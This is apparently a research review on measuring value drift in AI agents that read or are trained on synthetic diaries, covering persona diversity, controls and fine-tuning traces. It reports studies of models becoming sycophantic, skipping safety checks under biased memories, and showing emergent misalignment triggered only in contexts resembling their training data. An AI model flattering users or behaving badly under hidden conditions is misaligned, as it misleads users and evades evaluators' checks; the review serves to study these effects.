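Coverage and dimensionality need to be considered together. Qwen3-4B had the best coverage, but its personas varied in only about half as many ways as people do. MiniMax-M2-Her, a role-play model, had a dimensionality of 22.3 but a coverage of 0.06, so its personas varied in ways that people don't. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 brought little improvement. Some clustering may come from the personas, because each personality trait could only be low, neutral or high.

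Those levels also let the researchers measure fidelity, the rank correlation between a persona's assigned level and its test score. Polarization is the gap between the average scores of the high and low groups, divided by the standard deviation within the groups. All five models with a fidelity above 0.9 had a polarization between 7.7 and 13.7. Qwen3-32B was highest on both measures, with a fidelity of 0.94 and a polarization of 13.7.

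The two go together because a rank correlation depends only on order. A model can keep every "high" persona above every "low" one by scoring the first group 5 and the second group 1. On a five-point scale the averages can differ by at most 4 points. A polarization of 13.7 therefore means that scores within a group typically varied by less than about 0.3 points, so the personas in each group were nearly interchangeable.

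Xiao and colleagues compare these figures with differences between human groups, which are usually 0.1 to 0.5. That comparison is too harsh, because nobody chose those groups for their personality. If a researcher ranked people by a normally distributed trait and compared the top third with the bottom third, the gap would be about 4.1, and the most faithful models produced even larger gaps.

A model's performance on one task was a poor guide to its performance on another. CoSER-Llama-8B answered "3" to 83.7% of the personality items but used the widest range of answers of any model on the moral dilemmas. Political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in moral answers, but the prompt told the model to judge as an impartial observer, which could have weakened the persona's influence. The study did not test general-purpose GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and most of its models had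 32 billion parameters or fewer.

### Richer descriptions and missing individuals

Adding detail to personas does not always make them more distinct. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) argues for more detailed and realistic profiles, but Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, found that extra attributes made personas less distinct inside the model. They averaged the model's internal activations over its answers to a fixed set of questions and measured the distance between personas. In a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the mean distance was 14.38 when personas specified only age and gender, 7.55 with education added, and 5.90 with decision style and background as well.

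Part of this fall is expected, because personas that have only an age and a gender must differ in at least one of them, while some pairs in a richer set differ only in education. But if there were eight combinations of age and gender, only about one pair in eight would share both, which is too few to explain a fall of 59%. The length of the persona descriptions isn't the cause either, since rewriting the same attributes in anything from 12 to 2,050 tokens gave distances between 9.9 and 15.4, with no steady trend.

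Internal distances may not correspond to differences in the finished text, but a practical test gave a similar result. Personas were used to predict whether companies' social media posts would get high engagement. Those with only an age and gender were right 61.8% of the time, compared with 52.7% for detailed customer profiles generated by a model and 50.7% for detailed profiles defined for the brand. The profiles also described different people, so detail is not the only possible explanation for the gap in accuracy.

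In a much larger study, *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 personas from real respondents to the European Social Survey, using 31 attributes each. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 attitude questions that the same respondents had answered. The attributes accounted for 19% of the variance in people's answers. The variance they produced in the models' answers was equal to 62% of the total human variance for Gemini and 47% for GPT-5-mini.

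Here the personas had too much influence, while in the moral dilemmas they had hardly any. Both results could occur if a model relies heavily on whichever attribute seems relevant to the question and ignores the rest. For example, how much a respondent cared about nature accounted for 62% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers about personal responsibility for the climate, compared with 25% in people's. People with the same profile also disagree with one another for reasons the profile doesn't contain. Running GPT-5-mini repeatedly on one persona produced only 12% as much variance as the profile left unexplained among people.

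Much of that remainder reflects stable differences between individuals rather than noise. In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), people's own earlier answers recovered 58% of those differences, while a language model recovered about 10%.

Persona descriptions pose a particular risk in the diary study. If a description mentions that a worker follows rules, the generator may make that the theme of every entry. The researcher should leave out values closely related to the behaviour under study, unless they are part of the experience being tested. The neutral histories should use the same personas as the others.

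### Forty characters or one estimate

*Distribution-First Population Simulation* (Özkan, 2026) compared two ways of simulating how a population would react to a situation. In the first, a model played 40 characters, each based on a real Turkish respondent to the World Values Survey, and chose one option for each. In the second, the model estimated in a single response what share of the population would choose each option, as in verbalized sampling.

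Across four situations with five repetitions each, the most common option received an average of 69% of the characters' choices, compared with 36% in the direct estimates. The entropy was 0.77 for the characters and 1.46 for the direct estimates, equivalent to about 2.2 and 4.3 equally common options. The characters agreed most when one option seemed the sensible one. In an office diary about whether to check an order, checking seems sensible, so nearly all the invented workers may do it.

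This comparison has no human answers, so it can't show which method is closer to real people. A test on a past Turkish election compared both methods with the actual vote. The largest party won 42.6%, but the individual characters gave it 88.0%. The direct estimate was close to the official result, though the model probably remembered that result.

On survey questions, individual characters' answers varied less than people's answers, with 0.40 to 0.56 times the standard deviation, depending on the model. Direct estimates varied too much, with 1.26 to 1.37 times the standard deviation. Changing the temperature between 0.3 and 1.3 left the characters' ratio at about 0.5, because a higher temperature makes each character's answer more random without making the characters differ more from each other.

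Özkan therefore recommends estimating the shares first, then assigning answers to characters to fit both the shares and each profile. For diaries, the program that draws the events could give most of the skipped checks to the workers most likely to skip them.

### Where personas help

Personas are most useful when the goal is a wide range of ideas. In *Breaking Homogeneity*, Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 4 31B a set of open-ended requests, sending each one 50 times. The average similarity between responses was 0.946 without personas and 0.864 with randomly chosen ones. It fell to 0.798 with a procedure that repeatedly rewrote personas to be unlike existing ones, then selected five that were far apart. Across the same three conditions, the Vendi score rose from 1.39 to 2.17 to 2.81, and about 99% of the responses remained valid. *Persona-based Multi-Agent Collaboration for Brainstorming*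 (2025) likewise reports more diverse ideas from several agents with different personas.

Personas chosen to be far apart from one another tend to be extreme, so they are a poor sample of the people in an office. Moon and colleagues chose one set to represent ordinary personas, and it contained a close match for about 90% of the personas in the original pool. By the same standard, the most spread-out set contained a close match for only 0.2%. Spread-out personas are good for collecting forty kinds of working day, but not for estimating how often each kind occurs.

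### Drawing personas from real combinations

If the diaries are meant to represent real workers, the personas' attributes have to occur together as often as they do among those workers. Suppose 20% of an office's staff are trainees and 30% have worked there for over ten years. Drawing the two attributes independently makes 6% of the personas trainees with over ten years' service, even though the percentage for each attribute is right.

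Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, found this problem in a collection of one million Korean personas from Nvidia. The collection matched official statistics closely on age and sex, but according to its documentation, it treats sex, income, education and field of study as independent influences on occupation. Women's share of male-dominated occupations was two to three times too high. The share of men in military service barely changed with age, although South Korea conscripts young men.

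The simplest way to avoid impossible combinations is to copy each persona's attributes from one real survey respondent, as Suchecki and Florès and Özkan did. Few surveys contain everything a diary needs, and according to *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025), real datasets are too fragmented to combine into complete people. Letting a model fill the gaps brings back the details it generates most often. When Özkan added backstories, the match between simulated and real survey answers fell by 10 to 11 points out of 100. A short description with a few real attributes is the safer starting point, and a trial with longer descriptions of the same people will show whether more detail helps.

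### Comparing personas with repeated runs

Two diaries by different personas may differ only because any two runs of the generator differ. To check for this, the researcher has the generator write several entries for each persona, all from the same planned events, and compares the variation between personas with the variation between runs of the same persona. If the planned events differed, their effect on the entries could be mistaken for an effect of the persona.

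Suppose a reader rates how careful the worker is in each entry, from 0 to 10. There are three entries from each of three personas, and three from each of three real workers on comparable days.

| | First writer | Second writer | Third writer | Variance between writers | Variance within writers | Share between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 6, 6, 7 | 7, 7, 8 | 8, 8, 9 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 73% |
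| Real | 1, 3, 5 | 3, 5, 7 | 6, 8, 10 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 56% |

The variance within writers is the average of the three writers' own variances. The variance between writers is

between = (variance of the writers' averages) − (variance within writers) / (entries per writer)

For the generated entries this is 1 − 0.33/3 = 0.89. The subtraction corrects for chance differences between averages of three entries. The share between writers, also called the intraclass correlation, is 0.89 / (0.89 + 0.33), or 73%.

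The personas have only 18% of the real workers' variance between writers and 8% of their variance within writers. Because the variance within writers shrinks more, the share of variance between writers is higher for the personas, which makes them look more distinct than the real workers if that share is the only figure reported. The researcher should therefore report both variances beside the human ones. A share near zero would mean that the persona descriptions made no difference to the rating.

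Three personas are far too few for a real test. Xiao and colleagues required at least 50, with two or more usable texts each. In that study, persona accounted for 17% to 51% of the variation in the style of self-introductions, depending on the model. The share varies more widely across other studies, depending on how different the personas are and what the researcher measures. *Stable Personas* (2026) used a few personas with sharply different levels of ADHD symptoms, and persona explained 92% of the variance in self-reported symptoms. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), two models rewrote complaints in the voices of different personas, and an AI system estimated the probability of a monetary remedy. Consistent persona effects explained about 1.6% of the variance in these estimates within a complaint, and the choice of rewriting model explained 47%.

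The rating should therefore measure the behaviour under study. Simulated people may fail to express their assigned values from the start, as Atif and colleagues found, and personas that pass a questionnaire may still act alike. When Özkan had personas book flights, 80% chose the cheapest option. Middle-income personas chose comfort in 7% of their bookings and high-income personas in 32%, so income had an effect, but a much smaller one than the model's default.

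For the diaries, the researcher can leave the plan silent on whether the worker checks an order, then count how often each persona skips the check. If hurried and cautious workers skip it about equally often, the personas have not changed that behaviour, and the program should decide which checks are skipped.

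## Judging value drift in agents that read a generated history

The researcher gives the finished diaries to an agent and tests whether its values have changed. Any change in the results could come from the events in the diaries, from the way the generator wrote them, or from the test itself. Researchers have demonstrated several ways narrow writing might produce a false change or hide a real one, but only one piece at a time. No published experiment appears to have varied only the diversity of a history and then measured the values of the agent that read it. The claim that narrow histories distort drift studies is therefore an inference, and some parts of it have much better support than others.

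A change must also last to count as value drift. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that models' stated beliefs and behaviour shifted after debates, persuasion, long reading and research, but it measured the shifts immediately afterwards, so nobody knows how long they lasted.

### How generated text could produce false drift

A long stretch of text can change a model's answers to unrelated questions. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, gave eight copies of a Qwen model private briefings on a budget problem and had them talk in pairs for 30 rounds. Each copy answered a ten-item personality questionnaire before and after. The measure of change was

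d = Σ |score after − score before|

summed over five personality traits and averaged over the eight copies. Other copies spent the 30 rounds writing down their own thoughts, and others did nothing between the two tests. The table shows the average change for two different budget problems.

| Between the two tests | Community grants | Workforce budget |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, without a briefing | 1.19 | 0.98 |
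| Nothing, with a briefing | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| 30 rounds of writing alone, with a briefing | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| 30 rounds of conversation, with a briefing | 1.68 | 1.63 |

Copies that did nothing still appeared to change, because the questionnaire ran at a temperature of 0.7 and the formula counts every random difference as positive. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the questionnaire at a temperature of 0, copies that had only a briefing gave the same answers both times, while copies that had talked still changed by 1.23 and 1.09. The conversations therefore had an effect, but 1.68 on its own would greatly overstate it.

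Writing alone produced about three quarters of the difference between the conversation group and the briefing-only group. The rest could be due to chance (p = 0.14 and 0.39). This shows that a history can change a questionnaire score even when nobody in it is trying to influence the agent. However, the questionnaire measured personality rather than values, and the agents had written the text themselves.

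Text from another model can have a similar effect. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from an online forum, whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong each time. A response counted as overly agreeable if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Some models first read conversations that ChatGPT had generated about factual questions and writing tasks, with no information about the user. Compared with no history, this raised the share of overly agreeable responses by 15 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout and by 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

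With two weeks of real conversations from 38 students, the increases were 25 and 12 points. An impersonal history had almost as large an effect on Gemini as real conversations did, so comparing real conversations only with no history would have made Gemini appear to be adapting to the student. The Llama figures are less reliable because Jain and colleagues had to exclude the 55% of generated histories and 38% of real ones that made the model write nonsense.

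An agent could also pick up the generator's tone. In Ko and Geiping (2026), *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, seven models debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with a copy of themselves or a different model. Claude Haiku 4.5 often commented on the conversation itself, scoring 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the next-highest model scored 0.12. Its partners made more of these comments when debating Claude than when debating copies of themselves. Other models drew more flattery from their partners. These results show that tone can spread in a live debate, but they don't test whether an agent would pick up a closing moral from reading twenty diaries, so that remains an inference.

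The debaters also rated their agreement with each claim after every turn, and these ratings had no simple relationship to their tone. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to become more neutral, while Grok kept a strong position throughout. A test of values should therefore include choices, such as whether the agent checks an order, as well as written answers, whose tone could affect the score.

The debates also suggest that a long generated text can have a trend of its own. When a model talked to a copy of itself, its responses moved from a starting point shared by all the models towards a region typical of that model, whatever the topic. This also happened when neither copy had a side to defend, and when Ko and Geiping ran selected debates three times, the runs ended in similar regions. If a generator writes a year of office chat as one long exchange, the later months may differ in tone from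 the earlier ones even though the work is the same. An agent that followed the most recent text would then seem to drift. This effect on the agent is an inference from the trend that the experiments found in generated text.

One of the statistics behind this result is weaker than it looks. Ko and Geiping take the average squared distance between one model's final responses and those of the nearest other model, and divide it by the spread of the first model's responses. They treat any score above 1 as a sign of separation. But the average squared distance between two sets is

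spread of A + spread of B + (distance between their centres)²

so the score can never be below 1, and two completely overlapping sets with equal spread would score 2. Only four of the eight models with a score were above 2. The differences in conversational habits are better evidence that each model has its own endpoint.

Memory can also make an agent's answers less varied. *MemBubble* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol's diversity score for ten responses was 3.67 without memory, 3.54 with the full history, and between 2.16 and 2.81 with five systems that store or retrieve parts of it. Suppose that, before reading the diaries, an agent checks an order in seven runs out of ten. If a memory system makes it give its most common answer every time, it will check in all ten and look more careful, even though its most common answer hasn't changed. No experiment described here has tested for this in a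 study of values.

### Counting a bad start as drift

Atif and colleagues show most clearly how the starting measurement can cause a false change. They assigned each of 1,238 personas a position on two scales, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from a concern with security ("survival") to self-expression. The personas then held 3,895 conversations about topics such as irrigation limits and the retirement age, with each persona taking part in about six. After every conversation, a model summarized what had happened and how it might have affected each persona's values, and the persona received this summary before its next conversation.

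A judge model rated the values each persona expressed in its first two conversations and over its whole history. Under the strict criterion, a persona had to lean clearly towards its assigned side. The last column of the table shows what a researcher would find by comparing assigned values with final ones.

| Model | Expressed assigned values at the start | Drifted later | Final values differ from assigned ones |
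|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% | 53.9–57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% | 51.5–59.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% | 61.5–74.3% |

The last column follows from the other two. With GPT-4o, 55.8% of personas did not match their assigned values at the start, and only 1.9% changed afterwards, so the final mismatch must be within 1.9 percentage points of 55.8%. A researcher who counted all of that mismatch as drift would overstate the measured drift by a factor of about 30 for GPT-4o and 10 for Gemma.

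Judging drift from the population as a whole would be just as misleading. Personas with traditional, security-minded values made up 10.3% of those assigned, but 18.4% of the final population with GPT-4o, 37.2% with Gemini and 39.2% with Gemma. Personas with balanced values on both scales fell from 19.8% to between 6.6% and 13.0%. The society would appear to have become more anxious about security over time, although few personas drifted.

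Removing the demographic details from the prompts seemed to help personas express their assigned values at the start. In a test with 82 personas, the share that did so rose to 71% with GPT-4o and 68% with Gemini, but only to 39% with Gemma. Atif and colleagues chose these personas to cover all combinations of values evenly, so part of the improvement may come from the different mix of values. Drift rose slightly to 3.7%, 4.9% and 8.5%, but that is only three, four and seven personas.

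The drift rates may be artificially low. The judge rated the start and the whole history in the same prompt, and the whole history included the start. Suppose a persona's carefulness over six conversations is 8, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 2. The average falls by 3 points from the first two conversations to all six, but by 6 points from the first two to the last two. The prompts also told the personas that values are deeply ingrained and take time to change, which may have made them change less.

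The judge is another source of uncertainty. Its agreement with two human annotators was 0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and it agreed much more with one of them (0.67) than with the other (0.35). It would be better to have a judge rate the first and last conversations separately, without being told which is which.

GPT-4o's simulated speakers resembled one another in style more than speakers in human debates did, Gemini's were about as varied as people, and Gemma's were more varied. In content, the simulated speakers of all three models differed more from one another than people did, although the human debates covered other topics, which could affect this result. But when Atif and colleagues compared conversations by the same speaker on the same topic, all three models repeated themselves more than people did, in both style and content.

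The result for single speakers is the most relevant here because a synthetic history usually records one agent's experience. It also suggests another reason to be cautious about the low drift rates. An agent that says much the same thing in every conversation will look stable, whether or not it would act on the values it expresses.

### How a history could hide drift

A study cannot measure the effect of an event that the generator left out of the agent's history. If the generator avoids angry customers and serious accidents, an agent may seem stable only because nothing in its history put its values under pressure. This is an inference, but there is evidence that a small amount of the right material can have a large effect.

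*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* tested eight models in 105 work scenarios, in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. Each agent had five or six memories about a user's private life and had to choose the settings for a software tool. In one scenario, the user likes to skim novels and the agent has to merge a large product catalogue. The memory is irrelevant to the task, but it could lead the agent to choose a quick validation instead of a thorough one.

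The researchers ran each scenario with no memories, with biased memories, and with neutral memories that matched the biased ones in length, format and level of detail. Depending on the model, 38% to 83% of critical settings were worse with biased memories than with none, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral memories. Only the excess over the neutral figure counts as drift. The neutral figure includes random differences between runs, so not all of it comes from the presence of memories.

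These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. A model rewrote each scenario, in up to four attempts, to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2. Some of the memories also shared words with the tool's settings. Swapping memories between scenarios to remove this overlap left 85% of the effect in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% in GPT-5.4. The memories also described the user's preferences, not the agent's own past, so the study measured misplaced influence on a task rather than a lasting change in the agent's values.

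The study also varied the share of biased memories in the set and found that even a small share could produce nearly the full effect. If the same is true of work diaries, one vivid accident could matter more than nineteen quiet days, and a generator that leaves out the accident would remove most of the effect.

Comparing groups that barely differ is risky because the generator may not follow the plan. Suppose the plan calls for a skipped check in all twenty diaries of one group and in none of the twenty neutral diaries. The generator clearly mentions a skipped check in only 12 of the first group, and adds one to 4 of the neutral diaries because it suits the story. The difference in exposure is 12/20 − 4/20, or 40% of what the researcher intended. If the effect grew in proportion to the number of skipped checks, the measured effect would be 40% of the full effect. If four skipped checks were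 enough for almost the full effect, the study would find almost no difference between the groups. The researcher should therefore count the skipped checks in both groups before any agent reads the diaries.

When generated personas collapse into one character, testing twenty agents that read the diaries of twenty workers provides little more information than testing one agent twenty times.

### When an agent recognizes artificial material

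An agent that recognizes its history as artificial might ignore it and answer as usual. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice when text presented as their own was written by someone else. The study used everyday choices, such as between independent games and blockbusters, and kept only the questions that a model answered the same way in seven different wordings. The researchers then supported the other option by inserting fabricated reasoning, the beginning of a fabricated answer or a complete fabricated earlier answer.

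When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified the inserted text in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on the type of text, and never disowned text it had written itself. Stronger prompting raised the rate for false reasoning to 95%. Of the types of inserted text, the complete earlier answer is the most similar to a synthetic history. With that type, the model returned to its usual choice in 28% of cases without identifying the text as inserted.

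A model may return to its usual choice without having recognized the false reasoning. Rewriting that reasoning in another model's style made Claude models identify it more often, but had little consistent effect on whether they followed it. That depended mainly on whether the reasoning contradicted their usual preference. Likewise, an agent that normally checks every order may keep checking after reading diaries that record many skipped checks, simply because its preference is strong.

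Small technical details can also reveal that a history was generated. In one set of transcripts, the testing software had left hidden formatting tags in some messages, and removing them changed how often models denied writing the text. Researchers also can't conclude from an agent's silence that it noticed nothing. When Wang and colleagues only asked models to continue an altered conversation, the models almost never mentioned the alteration.

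These experiments show that some models can recognize altered text, but not that recognition hides value drift. They also used text presented as the model's own words, whereas an agent may receive diaries as notes from a file. Repeated phrasing and excessive coherence could plausibly make a history easier to recognize, but this is also untested.

Asking people whether a history looks real is not a sufficient check, because a model might notice patterns that people miss. In *PersonaForge* (2026), annotators who labelled 64 user sessions as real or simulated were right only 51.6% of the time, no better than guessing. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) uses a more suitable test, in which a judge model sees one real and one synthetic transcript, in both orders, and ranks them by realism. For the diaries, the judge should be a separate copy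 of the agent's model, because asking the agent itself could make it suspicious before the values test.

### Simulated projections and observed behaviour

The word "simulation" covers two kinds of evidence about drift. Atif and colleagues invented the people and situations but measured responses from real models. *Agent Drift* instead models how agents might behave. Its 847 workflows are based on the "behavioral characteristics" of GPT-4 and Claude 3 models, and its simulation parameters also determine which outcomes count as correct.

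In this simulation, task success falls from 87.3% in stable systems to 50.6% in drifting ones, a relative fall of 42%. Detectable drift begins after a median of 73 interactions. The results section calls these figures projections, but the discussion uses phrases such as "our data shows" and refers to observation windows of up to 18 months, so a reader who starts there could easily conclude that the drift was observed in real agents.

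The comparison is also partly circular, because it sorts workflows by a stability index that includes errors and human interventions, then reports that the less stable ones succeed less often and need more interventions. The very small p-values add little, since a simulation can produce any number of workflows. The 42% figure is a consequence of the paper's assumptions, but the paper is useful as a list of things to monitor in real agents.

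Such claims can lose their qualifications as other papers repeat them. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, which proposes a framework and reports no experiment of its own, cites *Agent Drift* for the risk that agents reinforce poor ways of working. The citation is reasonable for a possible risk, but it adds no evidence that the risk occurs. Before relying on a drift figure, a researcher should check whether a real model produced the behaviour behind it.

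### Controls, from simplest to most demanding

Each of the following controls removes one more explanation for an apparent change.

| Control | What it rules out | What could still explain a change |
|---|---|---|
| A measurement before any history | The agent never expressed the assigned values | Random variation between tests |
| No history between two tests | Random variation, repeated testing or a new version of the model | The presence of a long text |
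| A neutral history | The length, format and usual tone of the text | Differences in how the generator wrote the two histories |
| The same entries in shuffled order | A trend in the text, if the effect remains | A habit found in every entry |
| A second generator | A habit of the first generator, if the effect remains | Habits that both generators share |
| Real logs | Habits of generated text in general, if the effect remains | Differences between the real and generated events |

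The first measurement should use the same prompt, tools and memory system as the later ones, with the memory left empty. If the agents have assigned values, the researcher should decide in advance what to do with any that don't express them. Dropping those agents changes the group under study, so the researcher should report how many there were.

The researcher should retest the group with no history at the same time as the other groups, because a company may update its model during the study. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the DeepSeek runs with conversation and those without it used different model names, and the researchers had no record of the exact versions. A difference between those two groups could therefore come from the model. The researcher should also report the direction of each change. If half the agents rise by one point and the other half fall by one, the average absolute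 change is one point, but the group's average score has not changed.

The neutral history is the most important control for the twenty diaries. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) also used this control and found that memories describing a user's persona changed models' reasoning by 0.35 to 0.98 standard deviations, while irrelevant memories did not have the same effect. One neutral history is not enough, because it may have its own peculiarity. Zheng and colleagues treated each group of eight agents as a single observation because the agents shared a history. For the same reason, a hundred agents that read one pair of diaries provide good evidence about that pair but very little about other diaries.

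An entry that mentions "the printer again" makes no sense before the printer's first fault, so when shuffling, the researcher can move whole episodes and correct the dates. If the effect remains, a gradual change in tone is not needed to explain it. If it disappears, order matters, but the cause could be a trend in the writing or a real build-up of experience. Shuffling the neutral diaries as well helps to separate these causes. If shuffling also removes a change that their original order produced, the cause is probably a trend in the writing. Real records can have trends too, as in Al-Tawaha and colleagues' Enron study.

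The second generator should come from a different developer and write both kinds of history from the same plans. An effect that appears with only one generator probably depends on how that model writes, so an effect that appears with both is more convincing. If one of the generators is the same model as the agent, the researcher should also check whether the agent responds differently to its own style.

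Real logs come last because they are hard to obtain and to match. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) extracts the task from each real conversation, has a simulator attempt the same task, and compares the two sets of conversations on eight features, including length, emotion and errors. A researcher could similarly turn real diaries into plans, generate new diaries from those plans, and give the real and generated diaries to separate groups of agents. If the two groups change by a similar amount, the effect does not depend on the generator's writing.

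The real records also need to be varied. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that a uniform random sample of WildChat users was not necessarily more diverse than recent synthetic datasets. A subset of 5,000 users was more diverse than all the synthetic sets, but only because the researchers filtered the data and selected for diversity. Such a set would be useful for testing whether variety matters, but would exaggerate how varied ordinary users are. The real conversations were also harder to interpret, and annotators rejected or doubted more of the personal details that a model extracted from them. An agent may have the same difficulty with real diaries, so its values might change less after reading them only because it understood less of what happened.

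## Judging value drift in agents trained on generated text

Training an agent on diaries usually takes thousands of entries instead of twenty, so any pattern the generator tends to repeat appears thousands of times in the training data. Researchers cannot remove the diaries' influence after training, and have to distinguish a change in the agent's values from a topic, layout or tone it also learned from the diaries.

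### How a shared habit becomes a constant bias

Training adjusts a model's parameters in the direction that makes the training text more probable. Suppose the adjustment from each diary entry has two parts. One part, c, is the same for every entry because the entries share a setting and a style. The other, eᵢ, depends on that entry's events and points in a random direction. After n entries, the total is

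total = n × c + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)

The shared part grows in proportion to n, while the random parts partly cancel, so their sum grows only in proportion to √n. If c is a tenth the size of a typical eᵢ, the two sums are about equal after 100 entries, and the shared part is ten times larger after 10,000. In real training, c shrinks as the model learns the habit, but the calculation shows how a weak habit can come to dominate.

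In the study of skipped checks, c contains the office setting and the closing lessons as well as the skipped checks, but the researcher wants to know the effect of the skipped checks alone.

### Traces of training in unrelated text

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for such a shared part inside 33 narrowly fine-tuned models. Twenty had learned false facts, for example about baking cakes, from synthetic documents. Six had learned to give harmful advice, six to play a guessing game about a secret word, and one to love cats. The models had 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

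The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text. They recorded the activations, which are the numbers a model computes internally as it reads, at the middle layer for the first five tokens. For each of the five positions they then calculated

δ = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before)

Fine-tuning appears to have affected more than how a model handled its own topic, since δ would otherwise contain little information about that topic. When the researchers translated δ into tokens, 20% to 80% of the top 20 at the most informative position were relevant to the training topic. Adding δ to a model's activations also made its answers resemble the training data. For example, a model trained on the cake documents started describing a cake-baking method when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

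An investigating agent based on GPT-5 then had to work out what each model had been trained to do. With these results and five questions to the models, it identified the broad aim in 91% of cases. Without the results, it did so in 39%, even with 50 questions. The 91% includes any grade of at least 2 out of 5, and for the false-fact models a 2 required identifying only the general topic. The agent could less often tell what the training had taught. It reached a grade of 4 or more for 30% of the models with the results and 1% without them.

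Minder and colleagues suspected that δ was a form of overfitting, meaning that the models had learned something useful for predicting the training documents but not other text. They tested this on false-fact models built on three small models, by restoring the original activations in the direction of δ and leaving the rest alone:

new activation = P × (activation before) + (1 − P) × (activation after)

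Here P picks out the part of an activation that lies along δ. Replacing that part made all three models worse at predicting their training documents, so the bias had been helping there. The Qwen and Llama models became better at predicting ordinary web text, as overfitting would imply. The Gemma model became slightly worse at it, but replacing an arbitrary direction did about as much harm, so its result is weak evidence for or against overfitting.

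Mixing ordinary web text into the training data reduced the traces. Adding 4,000 pieces of text to 40,000 training documents, a ratio of 1:0.1, reduced them greatly, and at 1:1 the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2. The added text also weakened learning. At 1:0.1, the traces in the Llama model fell to the baseline, but the model also lost some of its belief in the false facts. The other two models lost less. Diluting a set of diaries in the same way could remove part of the value drift that the researcher wants to measure.

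These experiments measured traces of training, not values, so applying them to value drift is an inference. The inference is reasonable for narrow diaries, because the traces were strongest after narrow training and nearly absent after broad training on chat. *Diff Mining* (2026) also recovered the training topics of narrowly trained models by comparing output probabilities instead of activations, so the finding does not depend on one technique.

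### Mixing can hide a change

Later studies make the case for mixing in unrelated text less clear. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small models harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines in any military context. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Adding unrelated text at a 1:1 ratio made the quirk substantially harder to detect in two of eight comparisons and easier in two, with little difference in the other four. The earlier reduction may therefore have come partly from weaker learning, although the two studies also used different models and detection methods.

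Adding chat data to the training text can itself change how a model writes. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained models to make biased medical decisions, with and without chat data. In all six comparisons, the chat data made the models' written reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's. With one heavily formatted chat dataset, 11.1% of the reasoning contained bullet lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model. Wang, Bau and Wallace advise against adding chat data by default. However, their models had almost no readable traces even without chat data, so there was little for it to remove.

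Mixed training data can also confine a change to certain situations. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, where training on one kind of harmful behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of general questions, but to 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data. In another experiment, 20% of the training data were recipes for poisonous fish dishes. The model answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

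An agent trained on diaries and ordinary text could pass a questionnaire and still skip checks in an office like the one in the diaries.

### When only the style changes

The best evidence that style can affect behaviour comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They rewrote the model's responses in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the content, then trained five models on them. The rate of wrong answers to questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. When users stated a false belief, the increase was 11 points.

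Two of the models also had control versions, trained on the same conversations with the responses rewritten in a cold style. The control versions' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, so neither the conversations nor the training process explains the effect of warmth. However, warmth can affect what a reply says as well as its style, because a warm reply may avoid contradicting someone. Ending a diary entry with a lesson may have a smaller effect, or none.

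The format of training text can also cause what looks like a change in character. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), models trained on very short answers from the game show *Family Feud* wrote shorter responses in general, and their ability to show empathy and write stories also changed. An evaluator could mistake the shorter responses for a loss of concern for others. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that accidental links between format and content affect how leading models behave. For example, a question's format could lead a model to reject true facts.

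In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured values directly during training. They asked models 550 questions on 11 topics and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. When a small Llama base model was trained on WildChat, the neutral share of its answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and was close to its peak after 9% of training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a synthetic instruction dataset, the neutral share rose by only 1 point, while the supportive share rose by 15.

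This result shows that ordinary training data can change expressed values quickly, so a diary study should test the agent several times during training, especially near the start. Bhatia and colleagues started from base models, though, and a finished assistant may have more settled values. The result also doesn't show whether generated text shifts values more or less than human text, because a model also wrote the responses in WildChat and the two datasets differ in content.

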